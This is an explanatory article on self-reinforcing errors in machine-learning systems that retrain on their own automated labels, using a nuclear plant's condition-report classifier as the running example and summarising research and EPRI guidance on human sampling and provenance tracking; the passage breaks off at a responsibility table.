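# Feedback Loops in AI Systems That Retrain on Their Own Decisions, and the Human Review That Breaks Them

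## How a system comes to learn from its own decisions

Many organisations use machine-learning models to make routine decisions in bulk, such as which incident reports need attention, which card payments to block, where to send police patrols, and which hospital patients to flag. These models learn from past examples, and because circumstances change, their operators retrain them from time to time on newer ones. By then, the model's own decisions have partly shaped many of the newer examples. This is a feedback loop: a system's decisions alter the data from which it, or its successor, later learns. A mistaken decision can enter the training data as if it were correct and make the retrained model more likely to repeat it, which is called a self-reinforcing error.

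*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, draws on experience at Google and lists feedback loops among the hidden maintenance burdens of machine learning, because they make it hard to predict before release how a model will behave. The EU's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, also uses the term. It applies it to high-risk systems that continue to learn after release, and describes the danger as "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations".

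### One report, from arrival to retraining

Suppose a technician at an industrial plant notices a leaking pump seal and files a short report, which a nuclear plant would call a condition report. Before automation, a committee read every such report and categorized it as "safety-significant" or "not significant". That category is a label, the answer attached to a training example. Several years of labeled reports are enough to train a model.

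*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the structure that most such systems share. The model is a function *f* that takes the known features *x* of a case (here the wording of the report, the equipment number, the department) and returns a prediction *ŷ* = *f*(*x*). A decision rule then treats the case as positive if *ŷ* is above a threshold *τ*, and as negative otherwise. The model is estimating *y*, the ground truth, which nobody knows at the moment of decision.

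Ground truth is the label that people treat as correct, and its source varies. For a loan, it comes from whether the borrower repaid. For a report about a pump, there is often no later event that shows which label is correct, so *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022), a guide from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), defines ground truth as the value that a human expert determines.

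Suppose the model gives the leaking seal a score of 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5. The system files the report as "not significant" and no person reads it. It writes that label into the plant's business database, in the same column where the committee used to enter its decisions. A record like this, whose label the system set with no human decision, is an automated record. Unless the database also marks where each label came from, an automated record looks the same as one the committee discussed and labeled.

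Months later, operators retrain the model by fitting it again on newer data. EPRI describes three ways to time this. Operators can train the model continuously, on each record as it arrives, but they seldom do because a constantly changing model is hard to troubleshoot and many techniques do not allow it. More commonly, they retrain on a schedule, every quarter or every year, or when a measurement crosses a limit, such as a fall in accuracy or a certain number of new records. They may also limit retraining to at most once every two weeks and require it at least once a year.

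Whenever the model is retrained, an engineer or a script exports the recent reports with their labels, including the report on the seal. If the leak did affect safety, that report's label is wrong, and the next model is trained on it as ground truth. Nobody has done anything unusual, since the database exists to run the plant, and for that purpose it makes little difference whether a person or the model filled in a column.

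The same column also spoils the measurement. Recall is the share of the truly positive cases that the system finds:

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

If 100 reports in a year concern safety and the system picks out 80 of them, its recall is 80%. But the database records the other 20 as negatives unless somebody has established that they concern safety. An analyst who takes the stored labels as ground truth will find 80 positives, all of which the system caught, and will compute a recall of 100%. To get the true figure, people have to review some of the reports that the system could have decided alone. This manual sample also supplies labels that did not come from the model.

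### Overfitting and self-confirmation

Classical overfitting means learning coincidences in the training data instead of patterns that hold for new cases. If one shift supervisor happened to sign most of the serious reports in the training years, a model may come to rely on the supervisor's name. As a standard check, engineers keep some human-labelled reports out of training and test the model on them. An overfitted model does well on the reports it was trained on and badly on those kept out.

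A model that trains on its own answers has a different problem, which is that it can overfit to incorrect labels it predicted itself. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) calls this "confirmation bias". The paper studies image classification where people have labelled a few of the pictures, and the network guesses labels for the rest and then trains on its guesses. This resembles the plant's database, except that the network makes new guesses after every pass through the data instead of every few months.

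With 4,000 human labels on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, the plain version of the method misclassified 11.4% of the validation images, even though its accuracy on the training data was high. Adding a technique that blends pairs of images and their labels, and so dampens the network's confidence, brought the error down to 7.2%. With only 500 human labels the same technique left an error of 32.1%. Arazo and colleagues explain why by splitting the quantity that training minimises into two parts:

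total loss = *N*ₗ × (average loss on human labels) + *N*ᵤ × (average loss on the network's own labels)

Here *N*ₗ and *N*ᵤ are the numbers of human-labeled and machine-labeled examples. When *N*ᵤ is much larger than *N*ₗ, agreeing with its own guesses counts for far more in the system's training than agreeing with people. The deterioration can also be sudden. In the experiments reported in *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022), the accuracy of the machine-made labels fell non-linearly as the number of human labels shrank, and confirmation bias rose abruptly. An operator who automates a larger share of cases each year is moving in that direction, though experiments on photographs don't show at what point accuracy would drop in a power plant's system.

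Storing the model's label makes the next model more confident without adding any evidence about the pump, since anyone with the old model and the report could work out the label again. Confidence rises because the stored label leaves out the model's uncertainty. The model scored the leaking seal at 0.2, but the database records "not significant", in effect a zero. The next model trains to reproduce that zero, so its score for similar reports falls. If the database had kept the 0.2, an ideal refit would have returned 0.2 again. Arazo and colleagues trained on such graded labels because they gave better results than all-or-nothing ones, though grading alone did not cure the bias. Practitioners at EPRI warn of the same effect in nuclear plants, where models that train on automated records would become "incorrectly more confident", but EPRI gives no measurement of it.

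Testing on held-out records, the standard check for overfitting, does not catch the problem. If an engineer sets aside a tenth of the automated records and tests the new model on them, the test measures how well the new model agrees with the old one. *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020) reports that in its own experiments, where a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model's labels, the student's training accuracy measures its agreement with the teacher. The paper also suggests that overfitting can lead to this problem, because a model that has overfitted to a small human-labelled set passes on its errors when it labels data for a second model.

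A model can sometimes gain from data it has labelled itself. Arazo and colleagues got results as good as any method of the time by taking precautions, which included putting a minimum number of human-labelled examples in every batch of training data. Even if the guessed labels carried no information, the unlabelled pictures still showed what pictures look like and which ones resemble each other.

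### When a loop exists and when it does not

The leaking seal shows only one way a decision can return as data. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) use terms from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of interconnected processes that change over time. They draw the path from person to decision as a chain of components and sort loops into five types by the component that the decision acts on. These types cover the examples they found in 24 papers on fairness in automated decisions.

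| Type of loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the system at all | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
| Individual | A person's actual characteristics | Recommended news shifts a reader's opinions |
| Feature | The recorded characteristics | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| ML model | The training or validation data | A hiring model gets data on skills only for people whom the firm hired |
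| Outcome | The result, before anyone observes it | A higher interest rate makes a default more likely |

Several types can occur together, and lending can involve all five. Some also have an adversarial variant, in which people respond strategically to the decisions, for example by opening extra credit lines to improve a score.

According to Pagan and colleagues, retraining creates no ML model loop, however often it happens, if each pair of features and label enters the training data independently of the model's decision. They call this an open-loop system with memory. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of 84 works, names weather forecasting as a field where loops are less common. Forecasting comes close to an open loop because a rain gauge records the rainfall whatever the forecast was. The plant would be in the same position if its committee still read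 every report without knowing the model's answer. If the committee knows the answer and tends to go along with it, the label again depends on the model, through the committee.

A bank that charges risky borrowers more may well cause some of the defaults it predicted. This is harmful in itself, but it becomes an outcome loop only when the bank uses those defaults again, for example to train or validate the next model.

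*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) defines feedback loops by the prediction, not the true label, so a correct prediction can start one as readily as a wrong one. A loop can also either increase or reduce bias. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender system with 1,000 users in two groups. With a sampling loop, in which users who got no recommendation left the platform and newcomers tended to come from the larger group, one group shrank from 504 users to 89. With a feature loop, the system at first underestimated one group's interest, but the error disappeared as new clicks corrected its data. Engineers call a loop positive when it amplifies a disturbance and negative when it dampens one, whether or not the result is desirable.

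This classification groups together some of the different ways that real systems come to learn from their own decisions. In a nuclear plant, a classifier writes labels that are later mistaken for human ones. In card payments and lending, blocking a payment or refusing a loan prevents the outcome from ever appearing. This produces selective labels, where outcomes are known only for the cases on which the system made a particular decision. In policing, the system chooses where officers go, and so where they can record crime. In a hospital, a warning leads to treatment, which changes the outcome that the warning was about. Language models can learn from text that they or their predecessors generated.

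Only the hospital is an outcome loop. The other four all fit the ML model type, but they need different repairs. The plant can remove the false labels by deleting its automated records before retraining, though this leaves it with fewer examples. Deletion doesn't help the bank, because nobody ever recorded the outcome it needs.

### A loop is not the ageing of a model

Models also get worse for reasons unrelated to their own decisions, such as data drift, which is a change over time in the incoming cases or in the relation between cases and correct answers. EPRI distinguishes three forms. The relation may change, as when a new procedure makes previously insignificant reports significant. The frequencies of different kinds of report may change, as when a maintenance outage brings a surge of one kind. Or the inputs may change, as when staff start writing shorter descriptions on a mobile app.

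In all of these cases, the world changes after the model is trained, and the usual fix is to retrain the model on fresh, correct labels. A self-reinforcing error can arise even when the world has not changed, and in that case retraining passes the error on to the next version of the model.

The two categories overlap because a loop can itself produce drift. Fybish and Susnjak separate exogenous shifts, such as the ageing of a hospital's population, from endogenous ones, which the deployed model causes. A reasonable test is whether the data would have changed in the same way with the model switched off. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (2024) describes how repeated learning makes the state of the environment depend on the learner, which breaks the usual assumption about where data come from.

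Monitoring for drift is therefore a poor way to detect feedback loops. The usual statistical tests compare new inputs with those in the training data. In the plant, the same technicians go on reporting leaks in the same pumps, so these tests detect no drift, even as the share of wrong labels in the database rises.

Drift and loops can also work together, which is probably more worrying. Suppose the plant installs a new type of pump whose seals fail dangerously. The model's training data contains no reports about this pump, and most algorithms, as EPRI notes, cannot indicate that a case is unfamiliar and may return a confident wrong answer. If people label the new reports, the next model learns about the danger. But if the system labels them harmless itself, that mistake becomes training data for the next model. The speed at which such an error spreads can be calculated, and depends largely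 on how many of the new labels come from people. Retraining less often slows the spread but also makes it harder to notice. Sculley and colleagues found that loops are harder to detect and correct when they work gradually, as they may when operators seldom update the model.

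## How an error grows from one retraining to the next

A short calculation shows how fast a model can lose positives when it learns from its own records. It is only an illustration and does not describe any real system. Take the plant again, where a positive is a report that concerns safety, and assume the following:

- Each new model misses 20% of the positives in its training labels, and it also misses every positive that those labels record as a negative.
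- People label a random share *h* of the reports, without mistakes, and the previous model labels the rest.
- Neither the people nor the models raise false alarms, and the mix of reports stays the same.
- Each model trains only on labels written since the last retraining.

Let *r* be the recall of the model now in use. People label a share *h* of the true positives and get them all right. The model labels the other 1 − *h* and finds a fraction *r* of them. The new training labels therefore contain *h* + (1 − *h*) × *r* of the true positives, and the next model finds 80% of those:

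*r*(next) = 0.8 × (*h* + (1 − *h*) × *r*)

The first model trains on the committee's labels, so its recall is 80%. If people label nothing after that (*h* = 0), recall falls to 64% with the second model and 51% with the third. The third model misses 49 of every 100 reports that concern safety, even though no model missed more than a fifth of the positives in its own training labels.

If people label some of the reports, recall levels off at the point where *r*(next) equals *r*. Solving for that point gives:

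long-run recall = 0.8*h* / (1 − 0.8(1 − *h*))

| Share labelled by people | 1st model | 2nd model | 3rd model | 5th model | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 64% | 51% | 33% | 0% |
| 10% | 80% | 66% | 55% | 42% | 29% |
| 50% | 80% | 72% | 69% | 67% | 67% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

An operator who retrains every quarter reaches the fifth model after a year. With 10% human labelling, recall eventually stops falling, but only at 29%. Baumann argues that whether a loop is positive or negative matters less than whether it converges to a desirable state. Positive loops can be stable if something in them saturates, and engineers design some signal amplifiers this way. The plant's loop is also stable, but its recall is too low for any plant manager to accept.

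The plant's own accuracy figures don't show this growing error. Held-out records carry the same faulty labels as the training data, so an engineer who tests each new model on them measures a recall of 80% every time. (The 100% in the earlier example came from scoring a model against its own labels, not its predecessor's.) However, the number of reports that the system flags does change. With no human labelling, the third model flags 51 reports where the committee would have flagged 100. The falling count is a clue, but it would also fall if the plant were getting safer.

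Mixing a few human labels into many automated ones does not help much, as the table also shows. If the plant receives 10,000 reports a year and people label 1,000 of them, a model trained on all 10,000 labels has a recall of 29%. If the operator trains only on the 1,000 human labels, recall stays at 80%, provided that 1,000 labels are enough to learn from. They may not be, because if 3% of reports concern safety, those 1,000 include about 30 safety reports.

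The calculation is probably too pessimistic in assuming that every model adds new mistakes to the ones it inherits. A model that copied its predecessor perfectly would go on missing the same 20 reports in every 100, and recall would stay at 80%. A model may even correctly classify a mislabelled report that closely resembles others with correct labels. Researchers have studied what happens in practice, but mostly with public data sets and simulated users rather than in working organisations.

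### How far a bias can grow

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) replaces the fixed 20% with a measurable quantity. Its motivating example is a website where some people tag their photos by hand and others accept the tags a model suggests. In the formal version, the first model trains only on human labels. Each round then adds *m* new examples labeled by humans and *k* labeled by the current model, and the developer trains a new model from scratch on all the data collected so far.

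They illustrate the danger with photos of female healthcare workers that don't show whether each woman is a nurse or a doctor. Suppose people have tagged two-thirds of them as nurses. A model trained to be right as often as possible will tag every new photo "nurse", so the share of photos tagged "nurse" will be higher in the new data than in the old. A model that tagged a random two-thirds as nurses would be right less often (56% instead of 67%), but it would keep the proportions the same.

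Taori and Hashimoto call a training method "consistently calibrated" if the bias in the model's answers stays, on average, within some small amount *δ* of the bias in its training data, whatever labels those data carry. They then prove a limit on how far the model's answers can move away from the original human labels, however many rounds there are:

bias amplification ≤ ((*m* + *k*) / *m*) × *δ*

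A simplified version of the argument starts from the point where the data stop drifting. If the training data have drifted from the original human labels by an amount *B*, and the model adds at most *δ*, its answers are off by at most *B* + *δ*. Each new batch contains *k* examples with up to that much error and *m* examples with none. In the worst case, the drift stops when the batch is no more biased than the data already collected, which means *k*(*B* + *δ*) / (*m* + *k*) = *B*. Hence *B* = *kδ*/*m*, and the model's answers are off by at most (*m* + *k*)*δ*/*m*.

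The fraction *m*/(*m* + *k*) is the plant's *h*, so the limit is *δ*/*h*. With *δ* at 20 percentage points and half the labels from people, the bias cannot exceed 40 points. The plant's recall of 67% is 33 points below what people would have found. With 10% human labels, the limit is 200 points, which is too high to rule anything out. The proof also requires that *δ* doesn't increase as the data set grows, and that the model's predictions don't affect which cases come in.

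Taori and Hashimoto ran the procedure on small pictures, half of which showed dogs. They began with 50,000 human-labelled pictures and added 5,000 per round for 90 rounds. The "human" labels in these experiments were the ones that came with the data set. When the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, the share it called dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points. When it labelled half, the share rose by 0.3 points. Classification accuracy also improved, by 1.6 points in the first case and 2.4 in the second, because the models had ten times as much data by the end. A model can therefore become more accurate on average while also becoming more biased, and its operator will see only the improvement unless somebody tracks the bias separately.

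Another experiment, on photos of activities such as cooking, went much worse. The researchers tracked activities where people had labelled about 70% of the subjects female. The first model already labelled 90% of them female, so *δ* was about 20 points and the limit was above 100%, where it had no effect. After 16 rounds the figure was 97% with mostly automated labels and 95% when people supplied half of the new labels. The extra human labels made almost no difference, even though about 60% of all the labels in that second run were human (the original 20,000 plus half of the 80,000 added later). In activities where most subjects were male, the models' labels shifted further towards male. A large share of human labels gives little protection if the training method itself strongly exaggerates the imbalance at each step.

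The third experiment used GPT-2, an early language model, to complete sentences, and the method of choosing words mattered most. Nucleus sampling draws each word at random from the likely ones, while beam search looks for the most probable sentence. The researchers counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average number per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The beam-search result exceeded the theoretical limit, which Taori and Hashimoto attribute to the lack of any guarantee that a model using beam search is calibrated.

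They also counted toxic completions, and this result is closer to the plant's problem because the loop made something rare even rarer. Of the human completions, 23% were toxic, compared with 14.5% of the first model's. The share fell to 11.5% with beam search but ended where it started with sampling.

Deliberately overfitting the model stabilised beam search, since a model that fits its training data almost exactly also tends to reproduce the data's proportions. Training five times as long reduced the final count of quotation marks from 5.7 to 0.8. But the model became far worse at predicting new text, and a quarter of its five-word sequences came straight from the training data.

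A plant can't reasonably decide at random which leaks are significant. Its threshold rule gives the same answer to every similar report, as the all-nurses model does, so it is one of the less stable methods. Graded labels, such as the leaking seal's 0.2, would avoid this problem.

The requirement that incoming cases stay the same may also fail. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026) examines neural networks in control loops, where the network's actions alter the states it meets later. It calls the resulting loss of performance "Action Error". One model in the study was unbiased when fitted but produced distorted amplitudes when it ran in the loop. Good calibration on the training data may therefore not be enough when a model also changes its own future inputs.

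### When people follow the prediction

In the plant, the model writes the label directly. Elsewhere, a person often writes it after seeing the model's prediction, so the result depends on how closely people follow that prediction. *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems* (Khritankov, 2021) simulates this with a service that estimates house prices, using the well-known Boston housing dataset. Two numbers describe the users. Usage, *p*, is the probability that a user takes the estimate into account at all. Adherence, *s*, sets how far such a user strays from the estimate, so despite the name, a low value means close adherence.

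The simulation starts with 30% of the houses. The price of each new house, either the original or one that a user chose near the model's estimate, replaces the oldest price in the data. After about every 20 houses, the model retrains on three-quarters of the current data and is tested on the rest.

On that test, *R*² (a score that equals 1 when the predictions match the recorded prices exactly) climbed towards 1.0 in the representative runs. It rose because the recorded prices had moved towards the model's estimates, not because the model had learned anything new about houses. A simple linear model started out worse than a more flexible one but overtook it after several rounds, so recent data could easily have misled an engineer choosing between the two. When fewer than half of the users adopted the estimates, the score did not always reach 1 and sometimes fell.

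Here the measured score improved, whereas the measured recall in the plant calculation just did not drop. Khritankov therefore advises operators to suspect a loop if a simple baseline model, retrained in the same way, keeps getting better although nothing else has changed. He also suggests looking for a loop wherever *p* may exceed 0.5 and *s* may be below 1. He had not tried either check on a live system. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* introduces a more recent detection method, which looks for drift that the model itself causes. The method performed well, but the tests used synthetic and semi-synthetic data.

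*A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning*, by Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, studies the long-run behavior of the same set-up. It treats each round as a transformation of the distribution of prediction errors, where an error is the difference between a recorded value and the model's prediction. The main theorem covers cases in which a stretched or squeezed copy of one fixed curve bounds that distribution from above. If the squeezing continues without limit, all the errors gather at zero. If the stretching continues without limit, the errors spread out until any fixed range of values contains almost none of them. If the squeezing settles at a constant, the distribution stays much as it was.

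The researchers found all three outcomes in simulations with 2,000 artificial data points:

| Usage *p* | Adherence *s* | What happened to the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (everyone uses the prediction) | 0 (and copies it exactly) | Shrank towards zero |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Stayed almost the same |
| 1 | 3 (and strays widely from it) | Spread further and further |

A user who follows a prediction adds a new record that differs from it by some amount. If that difference is usually smaller than the model's existing error, the next model is trained on less noisy data and its error falls. If it is usually larger, the data become noisier and the error grows. Veprikov and colleagues call the second case error amplification, a term researchers also use for clinical models.

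The error in the first row of the table is the gap between the model and the records. By the end, the records are copies of the model's predictions and the true values no longer enter the calculation, so the row's figures look the best of the three but don't measure the model's accuracy. This happens when tired reviewers approve everything. The evidence is also thin, as Veprikov and colleagues acknowledge, because they tested the theorem only on two synthetic data sets and with linear models.

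### When a model gains from its own labels

Sometimes a model does improve by training on its own answers. Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2024), in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, proved that this can happen when the original labels contain random mistakes. Their proof concerns a simple classifier that averages the training examples, counting each one as positive or negative according to its label:

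*θ* = (1/*n*) × Σ (label × features)

Here *n* is the number of examples, and each label is +1 or −1. A wrong label pulls the average in the wrong direction. But if the mistakes are random and affect fewer than half of the examples, they largely cancel out, and the classifier correctly classifies many examples whose labels were wrong. When it relabels the whole training set, the new labels are more accurate than the old ones, and a second model can learn more from them.

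In one of their simulations, this raised accuracy on new cases from 89% to 97.67%. In another, with the same amount of noise but the two classes closer together, it did not improve accuracy. The proof covers only cases where the labels are nearly random and the number of examples falls within a certain range. With too few examples, the first model is too inaccurate to correct anything, and with very many, it is presumably good enough already.

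A committee that occasionally ticks the wrong box makes roughly random mistakes, and a model trained on its decisions may well be more consistent than the committee. The model's own mistakes, however, depend on the case. Das and colleagues point out that even their simple classifier errs mostly on cases near the boundary between the classes. If a plant's model files all reports of a certain kind of leak as insignificant, the next model has no correctly labelled examples of that leak to offset the wrong ones. The first round of relabelling is therefore the most promising, and there is little reason to expect the same gain from a fifth.

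Das and colleagues got better results in practice by retraining a model only on examples where its answer matched the original label. Their data had random errors deliberately added to the labels to protect people's privacy. Accuracy rose by 6.4% on a set of pictures in 100 categories and by 11.7% on news articles. The method needs a label from outside the model for comparison, which an automated record doesn't have.

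The experiments by Arazo and colleagues on self-labelled photographs bear more directly on whether to discard automated labels. Their error rates on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training method | 500 human labels | 4,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 43.6% | 19.3% |
| Plain self-labelling added | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| Self-labelling with precautions | 13.7% | 6.9% |

The first row comes from a different set of test pictures and somewhat different settings, so small differences mean little, but these are large. With 4,000 human labels, plain self-labelling cut the error considerably. With 500, it made the model worse than ignoring the unlabelled pictures, but with the precautions it made the model better than ignoring them. So training on human labels alone is the safe choice in the plant calculation, but it isn't always the best one, because that calculation leaves out what a model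 can learn from unlabelled cases.

The precautions are the two described earlier, with a minimum of 16 human-labelled pictures in every batch of 100. Without the minimum, a batch would contain about one, because only 500 of the 50,000 pictures have human labels. The minimum gives the human labels more weight without adding new ones, but setting it too high can increase the error, which went back up to 19.4% with 64 per batch. A different network, trained with the same recipe as the 500-label entry in the table's last row and column, had an error of 29.5%.

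Other researchers have reached a different conclusion about the mix of labelled and unlabelled data. *An analysis of over-sampling labeled data in semi-supervised learning with FixMatch* (2022) notes that two well-known methods, FixMatch and Noisy Student, got better results with a larger proportion of unlabelled pictures in each batch. FixMatch, however, accepts a guessed label only if the network is confident of it. Arazo and colleagues found that confirmation bias sharply increases a network's confidence in its wrong answers, so this filter is weakest where a loop has already reinforced errors.

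The quality of the first model probably matters as well. In the plant calculation, any starting value of *r* eventually leads to the same recall, as long as people label something. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* suggests that the starting point matters more in real networks. Guessed labels are least accurate early in training, and the study's experiments indicate that most of the overfitting to wrong labels may happen then.

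### Labels that only look human

All of these results depend on knowing which labels came from people, and that is getting harder. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that paid data labelers may hand the work to other AI models or let AI tools influence their answers. Suppose the plant believes that people label half of its reports, but half of those people copy the system's suggestion. Then *h* is actually 0.25, and long-run recall is 50% rather than 67%. If they copy from another model, the outcome depends on whether that model makes the same mistakes as the system.

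The operator can at least record where each label came from. Taori and Hashimoto mention that researchers at Google began to watermark their translation system's output because they worried it would learn from its own translations on the web.

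## Nuclear plants: a classifier that labels its own training records

The operators of a US nuclear plant must promptly find and correct anything that could make it less safe. They do this through a corrective action programme, in which staff file a condition report when they notice a problem, which may be anything from a broken office chair to a broken pipe (Reuters Events, *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*). A typical plant receives 10,000 or more reports a year, according to *CAP Intelligent Advisor* by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. The document describes one company's attempt to automate the work.

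A screening committee makes three decisions about each report. It decides how significant the problem is, mainly by judging whether it is a "condition adverse to quality", meaning a deficiency that could affect health, safety, the environment or the operation of the plant. It also assigns the problem to a group and orders the first actions, such as a repair or an investigation. The "safety-significant" label on the leaking seal is a simplified version of the first decision.

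At one plant that EPRI surveyed, five or six people met four times a week to screen reports, with input from another 20 to 30, and a management team met three times a week to review the results. The plant produced about 9,000 reports a year and spent roughly $112 to screen each one. Other staff go through the same reports to attach trend codes, which let analysts count similar problems over time. Others check whether the plant must notify the regulator, or whether equipment has failed to do its job under the Maintenance Rule, a federal regulation on monitoring maintenance.

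### What the classifier decides, and what it leaves to people

Developers train the classifier on tens of thousands of old reports and the committee's decisions on them. They have to leave out anything that staff added after the decision, such as the findings of an investigation, because a new report won't contain it. A model trained on such information does well in tests but fails in use.

The simplified system in the earlier calculation decided every report that people did not label. A real one decides a report alone only if the model's confidence is above a threshold, and the committee handles the rest. EPRI gives a formula for the threshold that saves the most money:

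threshold = cost of a wrong automation / (value of a correct automation + cost of a wrong automation)

In EPRI's example, the plant saves $100 whenever the system decides a report correctly and loses $2,400 whenever it gets one wrong. The threshold is then 2,400 / 2,500, or 96%. If the plant automates another 100 reports at that confidence, it gains $9,600 from the 96 correct ones and loses $9,600 on the other four. At 95% confidence, it would lose $2,500 overall.

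The formula can fail when serious reports are rare. EPRI says that usually around 98% of reports are not significant and 2% are. A model that has learned only this split would be 98% confident that any given report is not significant, and it would be right 98% of the time. Since 98% is above the threshold, the system would file every report as not significant and never find a serious one. The problem is that the formula uses $2,400 as the cost of every mistake. If missing a serious problem cost $100,000, the same formula would set the threshold for filing a report as not significant at 99.9%.

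EPRI advises plants to start with very high thresholds rather than the cost-saving one, and to lower them as evidence accumulates. The formula for the cost-saving threshold assumes that a model with 96% confidence is right 96% of the time, but in practice the two figures almost always differ. EPRI also suggests rules that send some reports to people whatever the model's confidence, such as those about safety culture or written by auditors, and it expects plants to keep screening the most critical reports by hand.

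The share of fully correct reports also falls as the number of fields grows. If the system fills in each field with 95% accuracy and the errors are independent, about 86% of reports with three fields will be fully correct, compared with about 60% of reports with ten.

### The loop that EPRI warns about

Once the system decides a certain kind of report on its own, people stop labeling reports of that kind, and the only new labels for them in the plant's database come from the system. EPRI warns that training on these labels could reinforce wrong decisions and reduce the variety of what the model has learned, as well as cause the overconfidence described earlier.

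Overconfidence does more harm in a system with a threshold. Suppose the model is 93% confident about a certain kind of leak, so the committee still screens those reports. The next model trains on thousands of automated records about similar leaks, all marked "not significant", and its confidence rises to 97%. The system now decides these reports without the committee, although nobody has changed the threshold or learned anything new about leaks. The earlier calculation used a fixed share of human-labelled reports, but here the loop could reduce that share at each retraining.

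EPRI says that including automated records in training "can have disastrous results", but it documents no case of this at a plant and reports no experiment on the question. Its advice on isolating automated records cites the paper on technical debt by Sculley and colleagues. The warning about the loop in nuclear plants is therefore based on sound reasoning and on evidence from other fields.

Nuclearn, an Arizona vendor, wrote the guide under contract to EPRI. Nuclearn's *Purpose-Built AI for Nuclear’s Daily Workflows* advertises automated screening and coding of condition reports. That commercial interest gives some reason to doubt the guide's view that automation is feasible and worthwhile, and its suggestion that utilities consider hiring an experienced vendor. It is a less likely reason for the warning about loops, because following the warning makes automation slower and more expensive.

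### Keeping automated records out of training

The first remedy is to mark every automated record and exclude it from training. This can be hard to enforce, because the training data comes from the same database the plant uses for its operations. EPRI suggests writing the export software so that it skips marked records by default, or filtering them out in a separate data warehouse. It also recommends clear instructions for new developers, who may not know what the mark means. A plant that buys its system should check that the vendor's product excludes these records.

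One mark per report showing where its labels came from may not be enough, because a single report can have a trend code from the system and a significance level from the committee. If developers exclude the whole report, they lose the committee's label, but if they keep it, they may train the next trend-coding model on a trend code that the system assigned. The plant therefore needs to know the origin of each field.

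Exclusion leaves a gap in the data, which the manual sample fills. The system picks the sample at random and sends it through normal screening. EPRI recommends a long-term rate of 5% to 10%, calculated as:

manual sample rate = sampled reports / (sampled reports + automated reports)

The percentage applies only to reports the system is confident about, since people see all the others. At 100%, the system only makes recommendations. At 0%, it saves the most labour, but nobody learns how accurate it is.

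The sample should be single-blind, by which EPRI means that reviewers don't know a report is a quality check. This keeps them from taking more care with it than usual. Single-blinding doesn't necessarily hide the model's answer, so a plant that wants independent labels would have to hide that too.

Even independent reviewers make mistakes. EPRI estimates, from experience rather than a study, that people get 1% to 2% of the most important fields wrong and more than 25% of trend codes. If a plant wants its system to be wrong less than 1% of the time, it can't tell from a disagreement alone whether the system or the reviewer is wrong.

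Excluding automated records also distorts the mix of training data, so EPRI advises reweighting what remains. Suppose a plant receives 20,000 reports a year and its system could decide 4,000 of them without human review. If people screen a 5% sample of those 4,000, they review 200 of them, plus the 16,000 reports the system is less certain about. Reports the system could decide by itself then make up 1.2% of the training data instead of 20%. Counting each of the 200 sampled reports 20 times restores the original mix. Developers can also repeat the sampled reports in the training data or drop some of the 16,000.

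### When the plant or the model changes

EPRI advises a higher sampling rate for a new system and after a large change, such as replacing one model with another all at once. A more cautious plant can give the new model a small share of the reports at first and increase that share if the results are good.

The plant also needs more sampling when procedures change. If managers reclassify which equipment counts as safety-related, old labels for that equipment become wrong. The plant can raise the sampling rate and the confidence threshold for a while, have people review old reports under the new rules, or send all the affected reports to the committee until there are enough new examples.

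The same approach deals with unfamiliar equipment, such as the new pump type mentioned earlier. EPRI recommends either a rule that stops the system from deciding reports about new equipment, or a second algorithm that detects unfamiliar reports. The committee then labels the first seal failures, and the next model can learn from them. Without either safeguard, a 5% sample would catch only about one in 20 of the failures the classifier wrongly filed as harmless.

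For every automated decision, EPRI wants the system to keep:

- the confidence threshold that applied
- a reference to the exact version of the model
- the categories the model could choose from
- the configuration of the whole system
- the information the model used, or a reference to it

These records let an auditor reconstruct a decision. Developers also need them for correct weighting, which depends on knowing which reports the system would have decided alone at the time, because the threshold may have changed several times since.

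EPRI also recommends an emergency stop, like the one on an assembly line, that returns all reports to people, for example when a retrained model performs worse than expected. The stop works only if someone notices the problem and the plant still has enough people who know how to screen reports.

### Why EPRI advises against continuous training

Continuous training is hard to troubleshoot, and EPRI expects it to bring only a minor gain in accuracy while adding "immense" risk and complexity.

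Another reason to delay retraining is that a report's label may be corrected after screening. Managers may change the report's significance a few days later, and an investigation may change it again weeks later. EPRI advises feeding such corrections back only after all human reviews are complete. A model that retrained immediately would learn the initial label even if it was wrong. With quarterly or annual retraining, many of the corrections arrive in time, and the plant can test the new model before using it.

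### Who controls retraining

EPRI gives sole responsibility for the system and its results to the process owner, the unit that runs the corrective action programme, rather than to the IT department, which usually owns a company's software. Before automation, that unit could change a screening rule by rewriting a procedure and briefing the committee. After automation, part of the rule exists only in the model, and as EPRI puts it, "you no longer train people, you train the model". If IT or the data scientists controlled the model, they would also control how the plant judges significance. EPRI therefore wants the programme's managers to be able to change settings such as thresholds without asking either group.

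EPRI offers an example of how a plant might divide the work. "Responsible" means doing a task, and "accountable" means answering for it. Four of the seven tasks are:

| Task | Committee | Programme team | IT | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
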